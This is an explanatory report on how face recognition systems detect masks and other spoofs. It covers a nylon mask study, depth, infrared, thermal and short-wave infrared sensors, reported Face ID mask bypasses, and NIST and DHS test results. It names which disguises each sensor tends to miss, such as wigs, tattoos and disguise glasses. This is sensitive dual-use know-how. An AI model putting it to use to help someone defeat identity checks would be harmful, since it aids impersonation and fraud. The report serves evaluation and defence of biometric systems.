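The terms the system selected are only a rough guide to how it works. For masks, it gave high weight to "resin", "plastic" and "edge", which are plausible clues, but also to "evil". For real faces, it gave high weight to "blinking" and "subtle movement", although a single frame can't show either. The system may have associated these words with real faces without detecting any movement.

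### The nylon mask study

The November 2025 study *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* provides a more independent test because it used five existing detectors without training them on the new masks. The masks are stretchy fabric printed with a photograph of a person's face. Twenty-five participants wore the study's 28 masks, 26 showing men and two showing women. Another 100 people recorded genuine selfie videos with the same model of phone. All the videos were one or two seconds long, and the detectors judged still frames from them.

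The team tested four versions of each detector. Each version's training data came from three of four public collections, which consist mainly of printed photographs and screens. The table shows the average results for the four versions:

| Detector | Approach | Equal error rate, front of face | Standard deviation, front of face | Genuine users flagged when 5% of front-worn masks pass | Equal error rate, back of head |
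|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF | Separating real clues from accidental ones | 1.95% | 0.94 | 1.9% | 6.28% |
| DGUA | Domain generalisation | 3.39% | 2.77 | 3.4% | 4.43% |
| FLIP | Vision-language model | 9.07% | 2.31 | 10.4% | 5.89% |
| LMFD | Coarse and fine image detail | 12.57% | 0.9 | 16.5% | 9.19% |
| GACD | Domain generalisation | 17.41% | 20.82 | 32.6% | 28.40% |

GACD's large standard deviation means its performance depended heavily on the training data. Given that average and spread, at least one of the four results must have been about 28% or higher and at least one about 7% or lower, so seeing only the best version would give a buyer a very misleading impression.

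The type of method predicted performance poorly. DGUA and GACD both use domain generalisation, but one had five times the error of the other. FLIP's broad training didn't give it an advantage over the two best detectors, and its error rose to 15.7% when mannequins wore the masks. The study didn't include the newer vision-language detector by Jiang and colleagues.

Three of the five detectors made fewer errors on masks worn on the face than on masks worn on the back of the head. The paper suggests that fabric stretched over a face blurs and distorts the printed picture in a consistent way that detectors can learn to spot, while hair and an uneven shape make masks on the back of the head more varied. The other two detectors did better on the back of the head. An assistant filmed the back-of-the-head attacks with the phone's rear camera, while genuine users used the front camera, so the difference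 may not come only from the mask's position.

The equal error rates are also somewhat optimistic for real use, because each threshold was chosen after the scores for the nylon masks and genuine users were known. A company has to choose its threshold before a new kind of mask appears, so its system might miss attacks or reject genuine users much more often than in these tests.

### The 2026 reports and results

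Benchmark.pl's *Kominiarki wracają. Mogą oszukać systemy biometryczne* (September 2026) reported, citing the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), that printed nylon masks could mislead advanced biometric systems. It added that they were cheaper and easier to get than silicone masks. In NTNU's own article on Forskning.no, *Ansiktsmasker kan true din digitale sikkerhet* (2026), NTNU professor Raghavendra Ramachandra warns that lifelike masks can fool systems ranging from phones to access control.

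These reports are probably based on the 2025 study, since Ramachandra is one of its authors and there appears to be no later NTNU paper on nylon masks. If so, the headlines overstate the evidence. The study tested whether detectors could tell nylon masks from real faces, but not whether a recogniser would match a mask to the person printed on it, so it can't show how often the masks would unlock a phone. Two of the five detectors also had average equal error rates below 4% on front-worn masks, though neither was trained on nylon masks.

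Igene and colleagues' detection results at distances of up to 100 metres are among the strongest published in 2026, though they come from only 26 people. *Decoupled Representation Learning for Face Presentation Attack Detection under Smart Glass Capture*, published in October 2026, extends mask detection to smart-glasses cameras, which move with the wearer's head, unlike a fixed camera at a gate. The paper lists as a limitation that the detector was tested on a single collection with a limited set of silicone masks.

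Laboratory results like these are weak evidence of how well the detectors in existing products work. In an August 2026 test by Chen and colleagues, phones and tablets often accepted a silicone mask.

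## What do depth, infrared and thermal sensors add?

Depth, infrared and thermal sensors can detect masks that look convincing in a colour image, because they may have the wrong temperature or reflect infrared light differently from skin. In *Biometric Face Presentation Attack Detection with Multi-Channel Convolutional Neural Network* (George, Mostaani and colleagues, 2019), a network that combined greyscale, depth, near-infrared and thermal images missed 0.6% of attacks and flagged no genuine faces. Partial disguises such as wigs are much harder to detect, and many systems have only a colour camera.

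### Depth cameras

A depth camera measures how far away each part of the face is. One common type projects a pattern of infrared dots and photographs them from slightly to one side. The closer the surface, the further each dot shifts in the picture:

shift = f × b / Z

Here, f is the camera's focal length in pixels, b is the distance between the projector and the camera, and Z is the distance to the surface. If f is 600 pixels and b is 50 millimetres, a dot on the tip of a nose 400 millimetres away shifts by 75 pixels, and a dot on a cheek 420 millimetres away shifts by about 71. On a flat photograph held parallel to the camera, both dots shift by the same amount, however good the print is.

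A mask has its own nose and cheeks, so this difference disappears. Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues warn that depth information becomes ineffective against masks that copy the complete structure of the face. Depth can still expose a badly shaped mask. The resin masks in 3DMAD had only approximate shapes, and George and colleagues report that a simple texture formula had an average error of 1.27% on their depth maps. The same formula had an error of 0.95% on the colour pictures, so depth had no advantage even against these masks.

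Depth cameras of this type also work best at close range, so they suit phones and access gates much better than CCTV. In the example, the dots on the nose and cheek would differ by only 0.15 pixels at 2 metres, compared with 3.6 pixels at 40 centimetres.

### Near-infrared light

Near-infrared light has wavelengths of roughly 700 to 1,000 nanometres, just beyond visible red. Melanin absorbs less of it than of visible light, so faces with different skin colours look more alike in near-infrared images. Paint that matches skin in visible light may look too bright or too dark in these images. Phone and tablet screens emit almost no near-infrared light, so a video replayed on one looks blank to a near-infrared camera.

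Results on masks conflict. In their study of seven latex and three card masks, Agarwal and colleagues tried five detectors on people and masks that weren't in the training data. The table shows the equal error rates:

| Camera | Best detector | Worst detector |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Near-infrared | 42.0% | 49.0% |
| Thermal | 10.8% | 24.5% |

All five detectors did worst on near-infrared videos, where four had error rates above 43%. The equipment may partly explain this, since the near-infrared videos had less than a quarter as many pixels as the colour ones. The detectors also used fixed formulas for texture and edges instead of learning which features to measure.

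In *Detecting Presentation Attacks From 3D Face Masks Under Multispectral Imaging*, by contrast, neural networks detected 3D masks more accurately in near-infrared than in visible light. Near-infrared also did well in the 2019 test by George and colleagues. The value of near-infrared therefore seems to depend heavily on the mask material, the camera and the detector.

### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera records the long-wave infrared radiation that objects emit from their own heat, so it needs no light. A bare face looks bright against a cooler room. A mask blocks the skin's radiation, so the camera records the temperature of the mask's outer surface instead.

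Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a very simple mask detector using thermal images in 2018. It averaged the brightness of the face and classified anything below a threshold as a mask. On the six custom silicone masks from their recognition test, it had an equal error rate of 7.5%. At a stricter setting that let 5% of the mask presentations through, it flagged about 10% of genuine users as masked. The thermal camera cost about $500.

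This detector doesn't have to learn what masks look like, so a new paint or texture shouldn't affect it. But relying on average temperature led to errors. Masks warmed up considerably when people wore them for a long time, and genuine users in spectacles looked colder because the lenses block heat from the skin behind them. The software also sometimes got the face's position wrong and included part of the cool background.

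A larger study, *Multispectral Deep Embeddings As a Countermeasure To Custom Silicone Mask Presentation Attacks* (Kotwal, Bhattacharjee and Marcel, 2019), used 21 custom masks and found that cheap thermal cameras were as effective as more expensive ones at detecting masks.

Thermal images also gave the best results of the three types in the latex study, where their lowest error rate was almost two thirds lower than that of colour images. The best thermal detector correctly classified 89.9% of indoor videos and 88.8% of outdoor ones. But Agarwal and colleagues collected their videos when outdoor temperatures were between −15 °C and 15 °C, and cold air probably helps by keeping the outside of a mask cool. If the air is nearly as warm as skin, or the sun heats the mask, the temperature difference between mask and skin could disappear. A genuine user who has just come in from the cold could also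 look like someone in a mask.

### Combining four kinds of image

Different sensors can compensate for each other's weaknesses. Bhattacharjee and Marcel (2017) found that flat attacks were easy to detect in depth images and masks were easy to detect in thermal images. Two years later, George and colleagues introduced the WMCA dataset to test combinations of sensors. It contains 347 genuine videos and 1,332 attack videos, made with more than 80 attack instruments. The attack videos include 379 of silicone masks, 137 of rigid masks and 71 of paper masks, alongside photographs, screens, mannequin heads and disguise glasses. The team warmed the masks with a blower before filming to make them harder to detect with the thermal camera.

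| Images used | Attacks missed | Genuine faces flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 65.7% | 0% |
| Colour (a different network, FASNet) | 17.2% | 5.7% |
| Depth | 11.8% | 0.3% |
| Near-infrared | 5.0% | 0% |
| Thermal | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| Greyscale, depth and near-infrared | 2.1% | 0% |
| All four | 0.6% | 0% |

The greyscale result makes the extra sensors look more valuable than they are. The team adapted the other parts of the network to detect attacks, but left most of the greyscale part unchanged so that it could also be used to recognise people. FASNet, a fairer comparison, had an average error of 11.4%, compared with 0.3% for all four kinds of image together.

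A single consumer device, which cost about $150 in 2018, captured three of the four kinds of data. Without the thermal camera, the average error was still only 1.0%.

The near-infrared result is far better than in the latex study, and the easy attacks in WMCA can't explain all of the difference. Silicone masks appear in 28% of the attack videos. If the test videos had the same mix, the network must have detected at least four in five silicone masks, even if every attack it missed was a silicone mask.

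George and colleagues then left one type of attack out of training at a time. The four-sensor network missed 5.0% of silicone masks, 0.6% of rigid masks and no paper masks when each type was new to it. They attribute this to properties that different attacks share. For example, a network that learns from printed photographs to flag flat faces can also detect a face shown on a screen.

Disguise glasses, including some with printed eyes, were the exception. When trained without them, the network missed 84.3% of them because they looked like ordinary glasses in most of the images. The team expects similar trouble with chin coverings, because beards make genuine faces vary there.

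### Short-wave infrared and the water in skin

Water absorbs light strongly at wavelengths near 1,430 nanometres, in the short-wave infrared. Skin contains a lot of water, so it looks very dark there, while dry materials such as paper look much brighter. A mask made of dry material can therefore look brighter than skin at these wavelengths even if its colour matches skin in visible light.

Software can compare two pictures of the same face, one at a wavelength that water absorbs and one at a wavelength that it absorbs much less:

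d = (I₁ − I₂) / (I₁ + I₂)

I₁ and I₂ are the brightness of the same point in the two pictures. Suppose a point on the skin has a brightness of 120 at 1,200 nanometres and 20 at 1,450. Then d is 100/140, or 0.71. A point on a mask with values of 110 and 90 gives 20/200, or 0.10. If the light is half as strong, the skin values fall to 60 and 10, but dividing by the sum keeps d at 0.71, so dim light doesn't make skin look like a mask.

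Heusch, George and colleagues tested this approach on a new dataset, HQ-WMCA, in *Deep Models and Shortwave Infrared Information to Detect Face Presentation Attacks* (2020). The dataset has 555 genuine videos and 2,349 attack videos made with more than 100 attack instruments. The cameras recorded seven short-wave infrared wavelengths as well as colour, depth, near-infrared and thermal images. As in WMCA, the team heated some of the masks.

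Short-wave infrared was only slightly better than colour at detecting masks, photographs, screens and mannequins. A colour network missed 2.0% of these attacks and wrongly flagged no genuine faces. The best short-wave infrared network missed none of the 440 attack videos but wrongly flagged 0.9% of genuine faces. Many of those videos show the same objects, so the result is weaker evidence than it would be with 440 different objects.

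The two approaches differed much more on disguises that left part of the face bare:

| Disguise | Test videos | Missed using colour | Missed using short-wave infrared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 36 | 69.3% | 0.6% |
| Makeup | 258 | 7.7% | 13.8% |
| Temporary facial tattoos | 24 | 0.0% | 95.7% |
| Wigs | 26 | 95.2% | 94.7% |

The tattoos were obvious in colour but invisible in short-wave infrared, where the camera recorded the skin beneath them. The glasses were obvious in infrared but not in colour. A system that raised an alert whenever either network did would miss at most 0.6% of the glasses, 7.7% of the makeup and none of the tattoos, and would flag about 0.1% of genuine faces. It could still miss nearly all the wigs, which don't imitate skin and may be worn by genuine users.

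None of these disguises was a prosthetic nose or chin. A silicone piece should stand out from the surrounding skin in short-wave infrared, but only if the software checks for small areas that differ. An older method classified each point as skin or not skin and averaged the results. It missed 99.8% of the disguises because most of the face was still skin.

More sensors don't guarantee better results. The type of four-sensor network that had done well on WMCA missed 59.8% of attacks in the full HQ-WMCA test, compared with 15.7% for the colour network. Short-wave infrared detectors can also perform poorly on images from unfamiliar equipment. When Heusch and colleagues tested theirs on 276 images from an older collection, the best equal error rate was 22.8%. The main problem was that the network scored genuine faces as suspicious. The older collection used only four wavelengths, which may not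 have suited the network.

### How a phone combines these checks

Apple's Face ID is the best-documented example of face unlock with extra sensors. Apple's *Biometric security* describes the main steps:

1. The phone checks that the user's eyes are open and directed at the device. Users can turn this check off in some circumstances.
2. It projects thousands of infrared dots to measure the shape of the face, and takes an ordinary infrared picture.
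3. It varies the order of the pictures and depth measurements at random and uses a dot pattern specific to that device. This makes it harder to fool the phone with recorded data.
4. A neural network turns the measurements into a mathematical representation and compares it with the stored one.

Apple's *Facial matching security* describes another network that looks for signs of photographs and masks. This check is useful because a well-made mask could have the right shape and pass the depth comparison. *Security company says a mask fooled Face ID on iPhone X* (2017) reports that Apple said it had worked with professional mask makers.

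Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* puts the chance that a random person could unlock someone else's phone at less than one in a million. The chance is higher for twins, similar-looking siblings and children under 13. After five failed attempts, the phone requires a passcode. The one-in-a-million figure is only a false match rate, and none of these three documents gives an error rate for masks.

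### Reports of masks unlocking phones

In November 2017, the Vietnamese security company Bkav announced it had unlocked an iPhone X with a mask. In Fortune's *A Researcher Says He Fooled Face ID on Apple’s iPhone X* (2017), Reuters reported that the mask appeared to work every time in several demonstrations. But Bkav declined to register the owner's face again and repeat the test. It said the phone and mask had to be at very specific angles and that adjusting the mask could take up to nine hours.

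Face ID can update its stored data when a near match is followed by the correct passcode, so earlier trials could have affected the result of Bkav's demonstration. There is no evidence that this happened, but the demonstration didn't rule it out. Setting up Face ID again beforehand would have made the evidence much stronger. NPR couldn't verify Bkav's claim, according to KQED (2017), and none of the masks Wired commissioned for *We Tried Really Hard To Beat Face ID—and Failed (So Far)* (2017) fooled Face ID.

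On 27 November, Bkav (2017) announced a second mask and said it had switched on the phone's strictest security settings for the test. This was the company's own account, not an independent reproduction.

A year later, the Forbes journalist Thomas Brewster tried to unlock five phones with a 3D-printed copy of his head. The head unlocked all four Android phones but not the iPhone X (Whittaker, 2018). Microsoft's Windows Hello also rejected it, according to All3DP's *3D Printed Head Unlocks Multiple Phone Models*. TechSpot reports that two of the Android manufacturers warned users that face unlock was less secure than other methods, and that one later made its phone harder to unlock this way.

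The head came from a detailed scan, so its shape was probably close to Brewster's. Depth alone is therefore unlikely to explain why the iPhone rejected it. The infrared picture, the attention check or the network trained on masks may have caused the rejection. The test used only one head, made with Brewster's cooperation.

In December 2019, the AI company Kneron reported that masks had fooled payment terminals in Asian shops (Roberts, 2019, *Airport and Payment Facial Recognition Systems Fooled by Masks and Photos*). According to 9to5Mac, the masks didn't fool Face ID. Identity Week reports that they didn't fool Huawei's system either, and that both systems use structured light, which measures depth by projecting a pattern. Kneron sells face recognition technology, so it had a commercial interest in showing that other companies' systems were weak.

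Newer phones aren't necessarily safe from masks. In the 2026 test by Chen and colleagues, a silicone mask often succeeded where flat attacks failed, as one would expect if the systems relied mainly on depth. But Chen and colleagues don't name the manufacturers, so their test doesn't show how Face ID or any other particular system would perform.

### Where extra sensors are impractical

Cost is one obstacle, because ordinary silicon camera chips can't detect light much beyond 1,100 nanometres and short-wave infrared cameras need chips made from more expensive materials. Several cameras also have to record the same part of the face at nearly the same moment. George and colleagues note that this takes careful calibration and that one sensor's lighting can interfere with another sensor.

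Remote identity checks usually have to work with the customer's own device, which may have only a colour camera. Even if the phone has Face ID, Apple tells an app only whether Face ID succeeded and doesn't give it the face data. A bank can therefore use Face ID to check that an existing customer's phone recognises its user, but not to compare a new customer's face with a passport. For that comparison, the bank needs separate pictures and its own mask detection.

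These sensors are harder still to use in CCTV. In WMCA, people sat about 40 centimetres from the cameras, and in HQ-WMCA, 50 to 60 centimetres, facing forward with a neutral expression. A surveillance camera may be many metres away, where a thermal camera with few pixels would record little detail of the face. Many CCTV cameras use near-infrared at night, but during the day the near-infrared in sunlight can overwhelm the camera's own lamp. Agarwal and colleagues recorded their near-infrared videos only indoors because they couldn't get good pictures in daylight.

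## How well do defences perform in independent tests?

In independent tests, the best presentation attack detection (PAD) systems stop nearly every attack, but most systems either miss too many attacks or reject too many genuine users. In a 2025 test by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), only two of 18 commercial systems met all of the department's thresholds. There is much less evidence on realistic masks. The clearest figures come from a 2023 NIST evaluation, in which the best algorithm missed none of 207 images of silicone masks.

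### What a laboratory pass covers

ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers how to test PAD and report the results. According to ISO (2023), it also classifies known types of attack but doesn't standardise detection methods. A laboratory typically fixes the software version and device, makes several examples of each type of attack instrument, and presents each one many times before calculating error rates. According to iTeh Standards' summary, *ISO/IEC 30107-3:2023*, the variety of instruments makes such tests statistically difficult, and testers should work in rounds to find out which instruments are effective.

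The standard defines neither levels of attack nor acceptable error rates, so the testing laboratory iBeta set its own, according to *Making sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a world of iBeta* by Paravision, which sells face recognition software. To pass, a system must detect every iBeta attack, but the limit for rejecting genuine users is often 15%. iBeta's public list confirms only that a product passed, so a buyer has to ask the vendor for the product's BPCER, the share of genuine users it rejects.

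The FIDO Alliance, an industry group, certifies technology for logging in and for checking identities remotely. In 2021 it introduced two levels of certification, one allowing an IAPAR of up to 15% and the other up to 7%, according to the revision history in its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025). These limits aren't directly comparable with iBeta's, because an attack counts towards IAPAR only if it also matches the target.

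A letter from iBeta (2023) describes a narrow test. The laboratory spent two weeks in August 2023 testing version 2.60 of one company's software, on a Samsung Galaxy S20+ running Android 13, against a single level of attack. The result doesn't cover later versions, other phones or better masks. It also isn't evidence about the printed nylon masks that researchers tested in 2025, unless iBeta tried something similar.

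A perfect score doesn't prove that the true error rate is zero, even for the instruments a laboratory tested. If a mask has a probability p of getting past the detector, the chance that N independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/N, which the FIDO Alliance calls the "rule of 3" and uses to interpret tests without errors. After 150 failed attempts, the mask could still succeed up to 2% of the time. If the laboratory made those 150 attempts with only three masks, the uncertainty about a fourth mask is much greater.

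One way to address this is to have testers search for weaknesses. ISO/IEC 19989-3 (ISO, 2020), a related standard for security evaluations, includes penetration testing with variations on attack instruments and a rating of the vulnerabilities found.

### NIST's 2023 evaluation

Ngan and colleagues tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attack presentations and 21,000 genuine ones. The algorithms received only finished colour pictures, so they had no depth or infrared data and couldn't prompt the user to blink. The team didn't tell developers which attacks it would use, so they couldn't tune their software for those attacks. After the test, the team named only the attack types that several developers' algorithms had detected well, including flexible silicone masks covering the whole head.

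Every algorithm attempted to detect impersonation, and 27 also attempted to detect evasion. The table shows the share of attacks that the best algorithm missed when it flagged 1% of genuine faces:

| Attack | Images | Missed in impersonation task | Missed in evasion task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicone masks | 207 | 0% | 5% |
| Printed photographs and screens | 1,417 | 0% | 0.9% |
| The same, with edges and hands out of view | 1,417 | 0.5% | 6% |
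| Protective face masks | 1,209 | Not tested | 0% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 1,119 and 3,310 | 7% | 13% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 619 | 13% | 62% |

The zero miss rate for silicone masks is encouraging but imprecise. By the rule of 3, the true miss rate could be as high as 1.4% even if all 207 images were independent. They probably aren't, since several may show the same mask, and Ngan and colleagues don't give the number of masks. The best algorithm also wasn't typical, as the tenth-best missed 6% of the silicone masks in the impersonation task and 68% in the evasion task.

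Both tasks used the same silicone mask images, so the masks can't explain the gap. Part of the gap arises because STCON, the developer with the best impersonation result, didn't enter the evasion task. But results also differed for the same algorithm, with one from CyberLink missing 1% of the masks when looking for impersonation and 60% when looking for evasion. Ngan and colleagues suggest that developers may have aimed the two functions at different kinds of attack.

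CyberLink's evasion result also depends heavily on the PAD threshold. Ngan and colleagues calculated that the algorithm would miss only 1% of the silicone masks, instead of 60%, if its threshold were strict enough to flag 4.1% of genuine faces, which is an extra three false alarms per hundred genuine users.

Attacks of undisclosed type 4 defeated every algorithm to some extent. To miss only 1% of them, even the best algorithm had to flag about 20% of genuine faces as attacks in each task. Public documents already described all the attack instruments in the test, so developers had access to information about this type.

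The pictures were easier than those in many real systems because the people cooperated, kept a neutral expression and sat or stood near the centre of the picture. Video helped some algorithms but not others. Across three types of attack, one STCON algorithm missed 9% of attacks in still pictures and 3% in videos, while one from Kakao Brain missed 1% and 4%. The comparison used only 79 attack videos, 10 of them showing silicone masks, so small differences could be due to chance.

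### Combining detectors

Ngan and colleagues also tried adding together the scores of four algorithms. Suppose one algorithm gives a mask a score of −0.2 and a genuine user 0.3, where higher scores are more suspicious. It ranks them the wrong way round. If a second algorithm gives them 0.9 and −0.8, the totals are 0.7 and −0.5, which rank them correctly.

This often worked well. The table compares the best single algorithm with a combination of four, again at a BPCER of 1%:

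| Attack and task | Missed by the best single algorithm | Missed by four combined |
|---|---|---|
| Silicone masks, evasion | 5% | 1% |
| Undisclosed type 1, impersonation | 7% | 0.4% |
| Undisclosed type 4, impersonation | 13% | 10% |
| Undisclosed type 4, evasion | 62% | 26% |
| Photographs and screens with edges out of view, evasion | 6% | 15% |

As with recognisers, combining detectors that make the same mistakes adds little. Combining a strong detector with weak ones can also work worse than using the strong one alone, as seems to have happened in the last row. The improvements may be somewhat overstated, because the team chose algorithms that had already done well on the same pictures.

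Speed and cost are practical obstacles. The four algorithms in the impersonation combination took about 11 seconds in total to process one picture on NIST's server, although a system could run them at the same time on separate processors. A company would also have to license software from four competing developers.

### The Homeland Security tests

DHS tests commercial systems for remote identity checks, in which people photograph themselves with a phone. It tests active systems, including their capture process, on live users, and passive systems on selfies collected earlier. In 2024, it evaluated six active and 15 passive systems with about 660 volunteers and more than 1,200 attacks. Facephi, one of the vendors, says that Class A attacks used printouts and pictures on screens, Class B attacks used paper masks and replayed videos, and Class C attacks needed special hardware and substantial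 resources.

DHS wanted both the share of attacks accepted as genuine (APCER) and the share of genuine users rejected as attacks (BPCER) to be below 3%. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports that none of the active systems met the BPCER benchmark, with rates from 3.5% to 58.6%. Ten of the 12 combinations of active system and phone type met the APCER benchmark for Class A attacks, but only six did for the harder classes. Nine of the 15 passive systems met the BPCER benchmark. The passive systems met the APCER benchmark in 21 of 45 combinations of system and attack class, less often for sophisticated attacks.

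Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*, while another had an error rate of 88% on simple attacks using printouts and screens. The median error rate for those attacks was 2%.

In 2025, DHS tested 12 passive and six active liveness detection systems. It measured the share of attacks each system missed (APCER) and the share of genuine users it wrongly flagged (BPCER). Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight passive systems met at least the minimum threshold for BPCER, but only Paravision's met the one for APCER. Paravision's system missed 1.7% of attacks and flagged fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. Only two of the other 11 passive systems came close to the APCER threshold. Among the active systems,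 Idemia's met every threshold, with an APCER of 3.3%, a BPCER of 4.8% and an average transaction time of 23 seconds.

An active system from Identy.io accepted no attacks but narrowly failed to meet the 5% BPCER threshold. The company's press release, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), gives a BPCER of 3.4% on Android and about 6% on iPhones. Although the system was tested in the active category, it doesn't require users to make gestures.

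These results don't include a separate error rate for realistic masks. The Maryland Test Facility, which ran the test for DHS, published one APCER for each system. Incode, another participant, says this is the error rate for the attack subtype that the system detected worst, and that the attacks included 3D masks. If so, Paravision's system missed at most 1.7% of any mask type in the test. But that figure might not come from masks, and a system with a high APCER might have detected every mask. A buyer mainly worried about silicone masks would need the error rate for those masks and the number of masks in the test.

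The DHS results also help to put perfect laboratory scores in perspective. Three companies with 0% APCER and 0% BPCER in iBeta tests had less than perfect results in 2025:

| Company | iBeta level with no errors | APCER in 2025 DHS test | BPCER in 2025 DHS test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision | 2 | 1.7% | Below 0.5% |
| Identy.io | 1 and 2 | 0% | 3.4% on Android, about 6% on iPhones |
| Incode (passive) | 3 | Second-lowest, but failed the threshold | Met the threshold |

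Incode says its Level 3 test included hyper-realistic masks and took place two to three months after it had finalised its software for DHS. It had improved the software in the meantime, so the two tests covered different versions. Each company also had a commercial interest in how it presented its results. Still, the comparison suggests that a system can score perfectly in a laboratory and still make errors with other attacks, phones or users.

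PAD is only one stage of a remote identity check. The customer must also show a document that the system accepts as genuine, and the selfie must match the photograph on that document. If genuine customers each have a 95% chance of passing each of three independent checks, only about 86% will pass all three. DHS's results were worse. Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans* reports that only 5% of more than 3,000 combinations of systems correctly verified at least 90% of genuine users.

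### Dim light and unattended selfies

Genuine users often take selfies in worse conditions than in a laboratory. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, measured how often nine commercial passive systems rejected genuine users in different conditions. In September 2024, 634 volunteers took selfies with an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22. About half took them in both office light and very dim light, with staff checking each picture. All of the volunteers also used an app that took the picture automatically.

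The vendors had set their systems to flag 1% of genuine users. The researchers counted a system as successful if its BPCER stayed below 3% on every phone. They also used a statistical model to estimate the effect on a typical system:

| Conditions | Systems below 3% on every phone | Modelled BPCER of a typical system |
|---|---|---|
| Office light, staff guidance | 7 of 9 | 1.4% |
| Office-level brightness, automatic capture | 4 of 9 | 2.8% |
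| Dim light, staff guidance | 1 of 9 | 5.4% |

Results varied almost as much by phone as by vendor. One system rejected no genuine users in office light, but in dim light it rejected 66% on the iPhone, 38% on the Pixel and 4% on the Galaxy. Testing it only on the Galaxy would have given little warning of the problem. The automatic pictures also had warmer, more frontal lighting and different cropping, so the lack of staff guidance may not fully explain the difference from office light.

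The study measured how often systems rejected legitimate users, so it doesn't show whether masks are harder to detect in the dark. But Howard and colleagues warn that a system's owner may respond to complaints by loosening the PAD threshold, which would let more attacks through even in good light.

### Age and skin tone

In the 2024 DHS test, active systems had an error rate of 9% for people aged 18 to 45 and 20% for those aged 46 and over, according to Biometric Update. The difference was statistically significant in 10 of 12 combinations of system and phone type, but gender, race and skin tone had no consistent effect. In the 2025 test, DHS again found higher error rates among older users for some active systems, Paravision reports.

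Biometric Update says that only one or two of the 15 passive systems in 2024 showed a significant difference for any demographic group. Older users' difficulty with active systems may therefore come partly from having to follow instructions or hold the phone correctly, because more of the passive systems should have struggled if older faces were simply harder to classify.

Ngan and colleagues compared false alarms by race and sex, after setting each algorithm's threshold to flag about 3% of white men. Rates differed between groups, but which groups had higher rates depended on the algorithm. The groups varied in size, from 665 pictures of Asian men to 9,265 of white women. With 665 independent pictures, a measured rate of 3% would have a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points.

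Even without a consistent pattern of bias, a biased product still disadvantages some of the people who have to use it, so each product needs its own results. The FIDO Alliance requires testers to recruit 25% to 40% of participants from each of three skin-tone groups, and the same from each of three adult age groups. But its lowest level of certification for remote identity checks requires only 25 participants. Each group would then contain about six to 10 people, too few to reveal anything but a very large difference. A fuller demographic evaluation is optional.

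All these comparisons concern genuine users. A detector might also miss masks of some tones more often than others, and testing that would require masks in the full range of skin tones.

### From missed masks to successful impersonations

Suppose that a mask matches its target on 80% of attempts and evades detection on 2%. If the two are independent, the share of attempts that succeed is:

0.80 × 0.02 = 0.016, or 1.6%

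Matching and evading detection may not be independent, because the same factors can affect both. Better eyes and skin could make a mask both a closer likeness and harder to detect. If the mask matched every time it evaded detection, the success rate would be 2%. Dim light might hide the mask's flaws but also make it a poorer match. If the mask matched on only 40% of the attempts that evaded detection, the success rate would be 0.8%. The two original percentages aren't enough to tell these cases apart, so testers should measure IAPAR directly by running each attempt through the complete system.

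The 2% may also be an average over masks of very different quality. If it comes from ten masks with equal numbers of attempts, and the detector always catches nine of them, the tenth evades it 20% of the time. If that mask matches on 80% of attempts, whether or not the detector catches it, an attacker using it succeeds 16% of the time.

An attacker with a 1.6% chance of success per attempt has a 4.7% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. Limiting retries reduces this risk but also locks out more genuine users whom the detector rejects.

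### False alarms and human review

In remote identity checks, as in a crowd on CCTV, most alarms are false if attacks are rare. Suppose that a service handles a million attempts, of which 100 are attacks, and that its detector has an APCER of 1.7% and a BPCER of 0.5%, about the same as the best passive system in the 2025 DHS test:

attacks caught = 100 × 0.983 ≈ 98

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000

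Only about one in 52 alarms is an attack. If the service faced 10,000 attacks in a million attempts instead, the same detector would catch 9,830 and raise about 4,950 false alarms, so two thirds of its alarms would be attacks. To judge the value of an alarm, a company therefore needs both a test report and an estimate of how often people attack its service.

The balance between the two errors also matters. With 100 attacks in a million attempts, a detector with an APCER of 0% and a BPCER of 6% would catch all 100 attacks but reject about 60,000 genuine users. It would catch about two more attacks than the first detector and raise 55,000 more false alarms.

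Staff can review the alarms, but that takes time and introduces new errors. At three minutes each, the first detector's 5,100 alarms would take about 255 hours. If the reviewers did as well as the briefed undergraduates in the super-recogniser study, who identified 80% of masks and mistook 13% of real faces for masks, they would confirm 79 of the 98 attacks and release the other 19, far more than the software had missed. They would clear most of the 5,000 genuine users the software had wrongly flagged, but would still block about 650.

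These figures are only illustrative, because the undergraduates judged a different set of pictures and the faces that software flags may be unusually hard to judge. A reviewer who only looks at the same selfie is also at a disadvantage. Asking the customer to visit a branch, or checking the account for other signs of fraud, would provide evidence that doesn't depend on spotting a mask in a photograph.
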